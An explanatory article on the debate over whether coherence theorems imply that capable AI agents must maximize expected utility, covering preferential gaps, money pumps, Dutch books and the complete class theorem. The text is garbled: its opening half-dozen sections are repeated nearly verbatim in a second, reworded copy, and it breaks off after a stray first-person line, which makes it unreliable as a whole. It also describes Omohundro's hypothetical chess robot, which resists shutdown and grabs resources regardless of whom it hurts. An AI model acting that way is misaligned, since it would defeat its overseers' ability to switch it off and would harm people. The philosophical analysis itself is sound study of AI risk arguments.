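# The dispute over whether coherence theorems force capable agents to maximize expected utility

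## What was the argument that capable agents will maximize expected utility?

In February 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, published the post *There are no coherence theorems* on the online forums where researchers discuss the risks of advanced AI. He observed that people in that field had been writing about "coherence theorems" for about fifteen years. These theorems were supposed to prove that any agent, meaning anything that makes choices, is liable to give up things it values and get nothing back unless it acts like a maximizer of expected utility. Thornley claimed that no such theorem exists.

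The dispute matters because a well-known argument for expecting trouble from advanced AI began with coherence theorems. Thornley, who disputed that argument, thought the theorems were "a moderately important part" of the basic case that AI threatens human survival.

### Expected utility

A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes more. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

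Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay by one of the founders of AI safety research, has an example with fruit. Suppose an apple is worth 1 to some agent, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to take the agent's apple and flip a fair coin, paying one orange on heads and three plums on tails. The expected utility of accepting is

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (3 × 0.5) = 1.75,

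against 1 for keeping the apple. In this case the agent comes out ahead whichever way the coin lands, so it hardly needs the arithmetic. Cut the tails prize to a single plum and it does. Tails now leaves the agent worse off than before, but the expected utility is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, which is still more than 1, and an expected utility maximizer takes the bet.

An agent might explicitly calculate expected utilities. In his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described an agent that lists its possible actions, uses its beliefs to work out the likely consequences of each, computes the expected utilities, takes the action with the highest, and revises its beliefs after seeing what happens. The theorems at issue concern the weaker claim that an observer could find *some* utility function and *some* probabilities that fit the agent's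 choices, however the agent makes them.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million to spend and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Suppose Robert accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and no option falls in between. He then acts as if a life were worth $510,000, and equally as if it were worth $590,000. He need not have any figure in mind, and he may find the idea of putting a price on life repugnant. In this debate, an "expected utility maximizer" is an agent like Robert, whose choices an observer can describe as always taking the option with the highest expected utility.

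### The four axioms

Which agents fit such a description? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in the 1940s, in terms of preferences between lotteries. A lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes, and a sure thing is just a lottery with one outcome at probability 1. Write X ≽ Y for "X is at least as preferred as Y", X ≻ Y for "X is strictly preferred to Y", and pX + (1−p)Z for the lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. The theorem is that an agent is representable as an expected utility maximizer if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, for all lotteries X, Y and Z:

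- **Completeness.** The agent can rank any two options, ties allowed: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- **Transitivity.** Rankings carry over: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- **Independence.** Mixing two options with the same third one does not disturb a preference between them: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Continuity.** If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse. That is, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, with pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z. So no outcome is so terrible that the tiniest chance of it must spoil any gamble.

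Independence is the hardest of these to see in the abstract, and people violate it. In the Allais paradox, which Yudkowsky gives in slightly adapted form, most people choose a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also choose a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million. But the second pair is the first pair preceded by a coin flip, where you get nothing on heads and play on tails. Independence implies that the coin flip should not change which option you prefer. No utility function fits both choices, even one in which the fifth million adds far less utility than the first.

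The "only if" half of the theorem is important to the dispute because it implies that an agent that violates even one axiom is not an expected utility maximizer. The dispute centres on the completeness axiom, which at first seems the least objectionable of the four.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

Completeness seems like a safe assumption because an agent who faces two options has to do something. If it reliably takes one, it prefers that one. If it wavers or tosses a coin, it seems to be indifferent, since no other attitude seems possible.

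Thornley's answer follows from the definitions, which all use a single relation, "at least as preferred as". For any X and Y, that relation can hold or fail in each direction, which gives four cases.

| X ≽ Y | Y ≽ X | The agent's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| holds | fails | strict preference for X (X ≻ Y) |
| fails | holds | strict preference for Y (Y ≻ X) |
| holds | holds | indifference (X ~ Y) |
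| fails | fails | preferential gap (X ∥ Y) |

The axiom of completeness rules out preferential gaps, in which an agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. An agent with a gap between X and Y still picks one when it must, perhaps at random, so a single choice doesn't show whether it has a gap or is indifferent.

A different test can, by making one option slightly better ("sweetening" it) or slightly worse ("souring" it) and seeing whether the agent then strictly prefers one of them. If the agent was indifferent, any such change creates a strict preference, however small the change is. In Thornley's example, an agent is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. If a dollar is added to one pot, the agent strictly prefers that pot. If a dollar is removed from it instead, the agent strictly prefers the other.

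Now suppose the agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and the return of its long-lost wedding album. It prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but it may still not prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If so, its attitude differs from the tie between the two pots, which an extra dollar would break. The agent has a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that survives a small improvement or worsening of one option.

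No utility function can reproduce that pattern. Call the egg A, the egg with a dollar A+, and the album B. If the agent has no preference between A and B, an expected utility representation has to assign them equal utility. The same goes for A+ and B. Then A and A+ have equal utility too, which contradicts the agent's preference for A+ over A. Anyone who thinks capable agents must be expected utility maximizers therefore needs a reason, other than the fact that an agent has to choose something, to think that capable agents will have no gaps.

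### Dominated strategies and money pumps

The argument was that agents that don't maximize expected utility lose out by pursuing dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. This criterion is attractive because an agent that pursues a dominated strategy fails by its own standards, so we don't have to assume anything about what it ought to want.

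A money pump is a sequence of choices that leaves an agent with something worse than it could have had. The classic example is an agent with circular preferences. Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and will pay a penny to swap a slice for one they prefer. Starting with mushroom, they pay a penny to swap it for pineapple, another to swap the pineapple for onion, and a third to swap the onion for mushroom. They now hold the slice they began with and are three cents poorer, even though nobody tricked them and they could have known every offer in advance. (Yudkowsky, who uses these toppings, charges for only one swap, which is enough to make the point because the person could have kept the original slice and the penny.)

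Yudkowsky also describes a money pump for the Allais preferences. A switch starts at A, and a coin will be flipped. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets nothing. If it lands tails, the agent gets $1 million for certain with the switch at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million with the switch at B. Before the flip, the agent is choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so it pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin then lands tails, the agent prefers the certain $1 million and pays another penny to move the switch back to A. It has spent two cents to return the switch to where it started. If the coin lands heads, the agent has lost the first penny and gets nothing, so in either case it would have done better to leave the switch alone.

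Writers on this subject variously say that such agents get exploited, get Dutch-booked (a gambling term for accepting bets that guarantee a loss), or shoot themselves in the foot. Thornley treats these as roughly the same phenomenon, except that exploitation requires someone else who gains.

Both of these victims have definite preferences at every step, and they make the losing trade by acting on them. An agent with a preferential gap is free to choose either option, and whether such an agent can be pumped became a major part of the later dispute.

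### The argument and what hung on it

Thornley set out the coherence argument like this:

1. There are theorems which state that, unless an agent is representable as maximizing expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

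The second premise is a prediction about engineering. Yudkowsky defended it in a summary that Richard Ngo later quoted, reasoning that if humans can easily work out that a behaviour is self-defeating, sufficiently strong and general optimization should already have removed it. He conceded in the 2017 essay that full coherence usually requires too much computation, but argued that any mistakes a very powerful machine still makes may be ones humans can't spot, so it will look coherent to them.

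Omohundro reached the same premise by a different route. In his *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he described a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, every day for a month. Natural selection had not removed this weakness because the bird's ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers. By contrast, a machine that can inspect and rewrite itself can look for weaknesses in situations that have not come up yet, and it has a reason to fix any it finds.

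Omohundro's chess robot is the standard illustration of why the conclusion worried people. The robot's only goal is to win games of chess. It can't win any more games if somebody switches it off, so being switched off is about the worst outcome for that goal, and the robot will act to prevent it. It will also try to get more computing power and energy, because they would help it win, with no particular concern for whom it hurts. In *AGI-08 Talk*, given in March 2008, Omohundro compared the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Survival and resources make nearly any goal easier to reach, and his 2008 conference paper *The Basic AI Drives* describes such tendencies as "drives" that will appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

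The full argument is that an agent that does not throw things away will maximize expected utility, and that an agent that maximizes expected utility will resist shutdown. For most of the argument's history, critics disputed the second step.

### From Omohundro to Grace

Thornley traced the claim about exploitation to Omohundro's paper *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007). In a talk at the Singularity Summit in September 2007, Omohundro said that the economists' original theorems began with a list of axioms that a rational agent was supposed to accept. He questioned why an AI that came about in some complicated way should obey them. He thought it would be stronger to show that an agent loses something by breaking the axioms, and he said that he had reworked the arguments to rely on such "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up resources with no benefit by the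 agent's own standards. He described three kinds of case: circular preferences between known outcomes, bets with objective probabilities such as roulette, and bets without them such as horse races. None of these covers an agent that simply has no preference between two things.

By his Stanford talk in October, Omohundro had changed the attribution. He presented the link between failing to maximize expected utility and losing resources as the basic content of the theorem of "von Neumann, Anscombe and Aumann". In Memphis the following March he again credited the economists. He was now presenting his own reworking as a classic result of economics, and readers with no reason to look up the original would naturally take it as settled. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critical assessment of Omohundro's paper, also accepts the result. It repeats that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem shows any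 other decision process to be exploitable, and instead questions whether AIs would really be driven to turn themselves into expected utility maximizers.

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that a "large family of coherence theorems" all point to the same structure, and concluded that an agent whose behaviour does not fit that structure must be visibly defeating its own goals. He says in a footnote that his demonstrations are not really coherence theorems, only "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". For an actual coherence theorem, he refers the reader to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, a result from statistics that he admits he does not know how to reduce to a simple demonstration.

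The best-known objection before Thornley's, Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), granted that anyone who deviates from expected utility theory "must be executing a dominated strategy". Shah argued, however, that every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function, so knowing that an AI will maximize one doesn't help us predict whether it will grab resources. For example, a utility function could assign 1 to whatever a robot twitching on the floor does in each possible history of the world, and 0 to everything else. The robot maximizes that function perfectly, yet nobody would call it goal-directed, and it is no threat to anyone.

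Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), reached much the same view by asking what kind of outcomes an agent has preferences over. Suppose a traveller goes from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco, paying $50 for each trip. If outcomes are states of the world at a moment, this looks like a money pump. If they are whole histories of the world, the traveller may just like round trips, and no set of choices could count as incoherent.

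Ngo objected that restricting preferences to momentary states excludes sensible aims. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads in every year of the next thousand, and no single moment contains enough information to tell whether that has happened. The traveller also never returns to the same state, because they are older, perhaps sunburned, and remember the trip. Ngo later added that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad thrust of his argument.

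## What was the argument that capable agents will maximize expected utility?

In February 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, published the post *There are no coherence theorems* on the online forums where researchers discuss the risks of advanced AI. He observed that people in that field had been writing about "coherence theorems" for about fifteen years. They took these theorems to prove that any agent, meaning anything that makes choices, must act like a maximizer of expected utility or risk giving up things it values for nothing. Thornley claimed that no such theorem exists.

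The dispute matters because a well-known argument for expecting trouble from advanced AI began with coherence theorems. Thornley, who challenged the argument, thought such arguments were "a moderately important part" of the basic case that AI threatens human survival.

### Expected utility

A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes more. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

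Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay by one of the founders of AI safety research, has an example with fruit. Suppose an apple is worth 1 to some agent, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to take the agent's apple and flip a fair coin, paying one orange on heads and three plums on tails. The expected utility of accepting is

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (3 × 0.5) = 1.75,

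against 1 for keeping the apple. In this case the agent comes out ahead whichever way the coin lands, so it hardly needs the arithmetic. Cut the tails prize to a single plum and it does. Tails now leaves the agent worse off than before, but the expected utility is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, which is still more than 1, and an expected utility maximizer takes the bet.

An agent might literally calculate expected utilities. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described the procedure in his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007). The agent lists its possible actions, uses its beliefs to work out the likely consequences of each, computes the expected utilities, takes the action with the highest, and revises its beliefs after seeing what happens. The theorems at issue concern a weaker condition, that an observer could find *some* utility function and *some* probabilities that fit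 the agent's choices, however the agent makes them.

In this debate, an "expected utility maximizer" is an agent whose choices an observer can describe as always taking the option with the highest expected utility. Yudkowsky gives the example of a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million to spend and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Suppose Robert accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and no option falls in between. Then he acts as if a life were worth $510,000, and equally as if it were worth $590,000. He need not have any figure in mind, and he may find the idea of putting a price on life repugnant.

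### The four axioms

Which agents fit such a description? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in the 1940s, in terms of preferences between lotteries. A lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes, and a sure thing is just a lottery with one outcome at probability 1. Write X ≽ Y for "X is at least as preferred as Y", X ≻ Y for a strict preference for X, and pX + (1−p)Z for the lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. The theorem is that an agent is representable as an expected utility maximizer if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, for all lotteries X, Y and Z:

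- **Completeness.** The agent can rank any two options, ties allowed: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- **Transitivity.** Rankings carry over: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- **Independence.** Mixing two options with the same third one does not disturb a preference between them: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Continuity.** If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse. That is, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, with pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z. So no outcome is so terrible that the tiniest chance of it must spoil any gamble.

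Independence is the hardest of these to understand in the abstract, and people break it. In the Allais paradox, which Yudkowsky gives in slightly adapted form, most people choose a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also choose a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with a coin flip in front, where heads pays nothing and tails leads to the original choice. By independence, the coin should make no difference. No utility function fits both choices, even one in which the fifth million is worth far less than the first.

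The "only if" half of the theorem is important to the dispute because it means an agent that violates even one axiom is not an expected utility maximizer. Thornley challenged the completeness axiom, which at first seems the least objectionable of the four.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

Completeness seems a safe assumption because an agent who faces two options has to do something. If it reliably takes one, it prefers that one. If it wavers or tosses a coin, it is presumably indifferent, and there seems to be no other possibility.

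Thornley's answer follows from the definitions, which all use a single relation, "at least as preferred as". For any X and Y, that relation can hold or fail in each direction, so there are four cases.

| X ≽ Y | Y ≽ X | The agent's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| holds | fails | strict preference for X (X ≻ Y) |
| fails | holds | strict preference for Y (Y ≻ X) |
| holds | holds | indifference (X ~ Y) |
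| fails | fails | preferential gap (X ∥ Y) |

The axiom of completeness rules out preferential gaps, where an agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. An agent with a gap between X and Y still picks one when it has to, perhaps at random, so an observer can't tell from a single choice whether the agent has a gap or is indifferent.

A different test can. The test is to make one of the options slightly better ("sweeten" it) or slightly worse ("sour" it) and see whether the agent then strictly prefers one. Thornley's example of indifference is a choice between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. Any change to the amount in one pot gives the agent a strict preference. If a dollar is added, the agent prefers that pot, and if a dollar is removed, it prefers the other.

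Now suppose the agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and the return of its long-lost wedding album. It prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but it may still not prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If so, the egg and the album were not tied in the way the two pots were. The agent instead has a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that survives a small improvement or worsening of one option.

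No utility function can reproduce that pattern. If the agent prefers neither the egg nor the album, an expected utility representation has to give them equal numbers. The same goes for the egg with a dollar and the album. The egg then has the same number with or without the dollar, which contradicts the agent's preference for the egg with the dollar. Anyone who thinks capable agents must be expected utility maximizers therefore needs a reason to think that capable agents will have no gaps in their preferences. The fact that an agent has to choose something is not such a reason.

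### Dominated strategies and money pumps

The argument was that agents that don't maximize expected utility lose out by pursuing dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy is better in at least one respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. This notion is attractive because we can use it to show that an agent is failing by its own standards, without assuming anything about what the agent ought to want.

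A money pump is a sequence of choices that leaves an agent with something worse than it could have had. The classic example is an agent with circular preferences. Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and will pay a penny to swap a slice for one they prefer. Starting with mushroom, they pay a penny to swap it for pineapple, another to swap the pineapple for onion, and a third to swap the onion for mushroom. They now hold the slice they began with and are three cents poorer. (Yudkowsky, who uses these toppings, charges for only one of the swaps, which is enough because the person could have kept both the original slice and the penny.) The pump doesn't depend on trickery, since the person could have known every offer in advance.

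Yudkowsky also describes a money pump for the Allais preferences. A switch starts at A, and the agent will get nothing if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the agent gets a certain $1 million with the switch at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million with the switch at B. Before the flip, the agent prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, so it pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin then lands tails, the agent prefers the certain $1 million to the 90% chance of $5 million, so it pays another penny to move the switch back to A. It has spent two cents, and the switch is where it started. If the coin lands heads, the agent has spent one cent and gets nothing, so either way it would have done better to leave the switch alone.

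Writers have many names for such losses, including exploitation, Dutch-booking (from the gambling term for a set of bets that guarantees a loss), and shooting oneself in the foot. Thornley treats these as roughly the same phenomenon, except that exploitation requires someone else to gain.

Both of these agents have definite preferences at every step, and they make the losing trade because of those preferences. An agent with a preferential gap between two options can choose either one, and whether anyone can money-pump such an agent became a major part of the later dispute.

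### The argument and what hung on it

Thornley set out the coherence argument like this:

1. There are theorems which state that, unless an agent is representable as maximizing expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

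The second premise is a prediction about what engineering will produce. In a summary that the AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Yudkowsky reasons that if humans can easily work out that a certain behaviour is self-defeating, then sufficiently strong and general optimization should already have removed it. He conceded in the 2017 essay that full coherence usually requires too much computation, but argued that humans may be unable to spot whatever mistakes a very powerful machine still makes, so it will look coherent to them.

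Omohundro argued for the same premise in a different way. In his *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he described a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. Natural selection removes only the weaknesses that lead animals to have fewer offspring, and the bird's ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself can look for weaknesses that would show up in situations it has not yet faced, and it has a reason to fix any it finds.

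Omohundro's chess robot illustrates why the conclusion worried people. The robot's only goal is to win games of chess. It can't win any more games once it is switched off, so shutdown is about the worst outcome for that goal, and the robot will act to prevent it. It will also try to get more computing power and energy, because these would help it win, with no particular concern for whom it hurts. In *AGI-08 Talk*, given in March 2008, Omohundro compared the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The same reasoning applies to other goals, since nearly any goal is easier to reach for an agent that survives and has resources. His paper *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in 2008, describes such tendencies as "drives" that will arise in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

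The full argument is that an agent that does not give things up needlessly will maximize expected utility, and that an agent that maximizes expected utility will resist shutdown. Critics before Thornley mostly disputed the second step.

### From Omohundro to Grace

Thornley traced the claim about exploitation to Omohundro's paper *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), and Omohundro's talks from the same months show how he developed it. At the Singularity Summit in September 2007, he said that the economists' original theorems started from axioms, which were conditions the economists thought any rational agent would accept. He questioned why an AI that came about in some complicated way would obey such a list. He thought it would be stronger to show that an agent is worse off for breaking the axioms, and said he had reworked the arguments around "vulnerabilities", meaning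 anything that uses up resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards. He described three kinds of case: circular preferences between known outcomes, bets with objective probabilities such as roulette, and bets without them such as horse races. He did not include the case of an agent that simply has no preference between two things.

By the Stanford talk in October, Omohundro was attributing the link between failing to maximize expected utility and losing resources to economists, presenting it as the basic content of the theorem of "von Neumann, Anscombe and Aumann". He credited the economists again in Memphis the following March. He was now describing his own reworking as a classic result of economics, and readers with no reason to look up the original would naturally take it as settled. Even *AI prediction case study 5*, which criticizes Omohundro's argument, accepts this version,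 restating the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem as a proof that any decision process other than expected utility maximization is exploitable. Its doubts are about whether AIs would really be driven to turn themselves into expected utility maximizers.

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay gave the most quotable version of the argument. He wrote that a "large family of coherence theorems" all point to the same structure, and concluded that an agent whose behaviour does not fit that structure must be visibly shooting itself in the foot. The essay argues from examples and does not include a proof. In a footnote, he says his demonstrations are not really coherence theorems but more like "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". For an actual theorem, he refers the reader to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, a result from statistics that he admits he does not know how to reduce to a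 simple demonstration.

The most discussed objection in those years did not challenge any of this. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah granted that anyone who deviates from expected utility theory "must be executing a dominated strategy", but argued that maximizing expected utility is too easy. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches, for example, perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to its doing exactly what it does in each possible history of the world and 0 to everything else. Yet nobody would call the robot goal-directed, and it is no threat to anyone. A utility function like this can be defined for any behaviour, so learning that an AI will maximize some utility function doesn't help us predict whether it will grab resources.

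Ngo came to much the same view in 2019 by asking what counts as an outcome in an agent's preferences. Imagine someone who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 more to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to get back to San Francisco. If outcomes are states of the world at a moment, this looks like a money pump. If outcomes are whole histories of the world, the traveller may just like round trips, and no set of choices could count as incoherent.

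Ngo objected that defining preferences only over momentary states excludes sensible aims. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads in every year of the next thousand, and you could not tell from any single moment whether that had happened. The traveller also never returns to the same state, because they are older, perhaps sunburned, and remember the trip. (Ngo later said he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad thrust of his argument.) But he too accepted that Yudkowsky's examples show how to money-pump agents who violate the axioms. He included completeness among those axioms, having just defined preferences so that an agent either prefers one of two lotteries or is indifferent between them, which rules out gaps in its preferences.

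Katja Grace answered Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), arguing that coherence matters because it can make some behaviours more likely, even if it strictly rules none out. She also argued that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour. Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes, and then accepts a dollar off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. Some utility function would make this ideal, but if the program just wants a good membership and more money for its user, it is paying an extra dollar a week for nothing and has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and a more coherent competitor would have an advantage over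 it. Grace guessed that such changes would usually make a system more goal-directed, but she did not claim to know how strong the pressure is, and she noted that humans have stayed incoherent for a very long time.

Grace comes very close to Thornley's question in one of her examples, but doesn't ask it. She imagines a creature that is "indifferent" to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls, and expects that as it becomes more coherent, it will probably settle on something like exactly twelve. But if the creature likes blue balls at all and were truly indifferent to buying at fifteen, it would prefer to buy at ten. By the sweetening test, it has a preferential gap. Grace assumed that this gap is a flaw that leaves the creature worse off in some way, and so gives it some reason to close the gap. Thornley looked for a theorem that would prove this and reported that there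 was none.

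## Do the cited theorems say that other agents must lose?

Thornley checked the statements of six results that people had called coherence theorems. The coherence argument needs a theorem that links failing to be representable as an expected utility maximizer with being liable to pursue a dominated strategy. Three of the six concern representation and do not involve dominated strategies, and two concern beliefs rather than preferences. Only the complete class theorem comes close to making the link.

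### Theorems that represent preferences

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem takes the probabilities in lotteries as given and shows that an agent can be represented as an expected utility maximizer if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. If an agent violates one of them, the theorem implies only that no utility function can represent it in this way. For example, the agent with a gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album isn't an expected utility maximizer, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will ever lose money.

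Leonard Savage's theorem, from the 1950s, covers acts whose results depend on the state of the world, without assuming any probabilities. If an agent's preferences between acts satisfy Savage's axioms, we can find both a utility function and a set of probabilities that fit those preferences. Roughly, we can infer the agent's beliefs from its bets. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than if a coin lands heads is treating rain as more likely than heads.

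Some defenders of the coherence argument thought it mattered a lot whether a theorem derives an agent's probabilities or assumes them. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay, whom Thornley quotes, calls Savage's theorem and the complete class theorem the primary coherence theorems because they derive the probabilities. The reviewer summarizes the coherence theorems as showing that any system either acts like an expected utility maximizer or throws away resources. The reviewer is right about the probabilities, but Savage's theorem doesn't involve resources, so it can't show that an agent throws them away. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, it shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility, and the first of Savage's axioms requires the agent to rank any two acts.

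The Bolker-Jeffrey theorem is a third result of this kind. It concerns preferences between propositions, including propositions about what the agent itself will do, so it does not need to separate acts from states of the world. Again, an agent that satisfies the axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility, and the theorem attaches no penalty to violating them.

### Theorems about beliefs

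Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a bet on a proposition with a stake S and a betting quotient q. The buyer pays qS, then receives S if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. The theorem is that if someone's betting quotients violate the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss to one side.

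Suppose an agent's quotient for rain tomorrow is 0.6 and its quotient for no rain is also 0.6. With a stake of $1 on each, it pays $1.20 for the two bets and collects $1 whether or not it rains. If both quotients are 0.4 instead, the agent makes a sure profit by buying both bets, so exploiting it requires getting it to sell them. The argument therefore needs an agent that will take either side of a bet at the same price. *Dominance and de Finetti's Coherence* (2022), a set of summer-school slides from SIPTA, a society for the study of imprecise probabilities, calls this "2-sided" or "fair" pricing, following the statistician Bruno de Finetti's version of the argument.

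An agent can violate that assumption without exposing itself to a guaranteed loss on these bets. Suppose it will buy either $1 bet for 30 cents or less and sell either for 70 cents or more. If it buys both, it pays at most 60 cents and collects a dollar. If it sells both, it takes in at least $1.40 and pays out a dollar. Yet it has no single betting quotient for rain, because at prices in between, such as 50 cents, it will neither buy nor sell. The Dutch book argument's single-price assumption rules out such gaps in an agent's beliefs, just as completeness rules out gaps in its preferences.

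Thornley doesn't need this point, because he is willing to grant the whole argument. An agent whose beliefs satisfy every axiom of probability can still have a preferential gap between the egg and the album, and no set of bets on the weather will give it a reason to rank them. The same goes for the second Dutch book argument he considers, which is about conditionalization, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new information. An agent that revises its beliefs by any other rule is open to a set of bets that guarantees a loss. This too constrains the agent's beliefs, and an agent needs more than good beliefs to be an expected utility maximizer.

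Cox's theorem is even further from what the argument needs, because it doesn't involve preferences or choices and therefore has no strategies that could be dominated. It shows that if an agent's degrees of belief satisfy certain axioms, they have the same structure as probabilities, so we can relabel them as probabilities without losing anything. Yudkowsky named it as one of the "professional-grade" coherence theorems. In his informal version, one plausible condition is that learning A and then B should leave you with the same beliefs as learning B and then A.

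### The complete class theorem

Yudkowsky's other example, the complete class theorem, is a much more serious candidate. It comes from Abraham Wald's work in statistics on which decision procedures are worth considering when you don't know the true state of the world. In *Complete Class* (2018), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski explains the theorem and argues that it is a better foundation for decision theory than Dutch books or money pumps. Those put the agent into hypothetical games with money, and it isn't obvious why an agent should care about games it will never play. The complete class theorem is about the decision the agent actually faces, and you can show the agent its mistake by pointing to a better option, without taking anything from it.

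In the simplest case, there are finitely many possible states, and the agent doesn't know which is the actual one. A strategy specifies what to do after each possible observation, and it may involve tossing coins. Each strategy has an average payoff in each state. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The theorem is that a strategy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the states.

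Here is a small example. An urn contains a single ball, either red or black. The agent can bet on red, bet on black, or decline to bet, with these payoffs in utility:

| Option | Ball is red | Ball is black |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 4 | 0 |
| Bet on black | 0 | 4 |
| Decline | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin to choose a bet | 2 | 2 |

Neither bet dominates declining, since each pays nothing if the ball is the wrong colour. But the coin toss does dominate declining, because it pays 2 on average whichever colour the ball is.

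Declining also cannot maximize expected utility, whatever the probability of red. If that probability is p, betting on red is worth 4p and betting on black is worth 4(1 − p). At least one of these is always 2 or more, and declining is worth only 1. If declining paid 3, the coin toss would no longer dominate it, and declining would be the best option for any p between 1/4 and 3/4 (tied with one of the bets at each end). The theorem guarantees that the dominance test and the expected utility test always agree.

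The proof is geometric. Each strategy is a point on a graph, with its payoff for red on the horizontal axis and its payoff for black on the vertical axis. Because the agent can randomize between strategies, it can also reach any point on the line segment between two available points. In the example, the available points fill a triangle with corners at (4,0), (0,4) and (1,1).

The points that would dominate (2,2) lie above it, to its right, or both. Because (2,2) is undominated, none of them is available. The available points and the dominating points therefore form two convex regions that do not overlap, and a straight line can always separate two such regions. (With more than two states, the line becomes a plane or, in higher dimensions, a hyperplane.) In this case the line is x + y = 4.

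The probabilities come from the line's equation, which gives x and y equal weight. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2. Every available point is on or below the line, so no strategy has a higher expected utility than (2,2) at those probabilities. The weights can't be negative, because then some improvements on (2,2) would be on the same side of the line as the available points. In the version where declining pays 3, the triangle has a corner at (3,3) and many lines touch it there, so a whole range of probabilities works.

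I think people found this impressive because the proof yields probabilities without assuming that the agent has beliefs about the ball.

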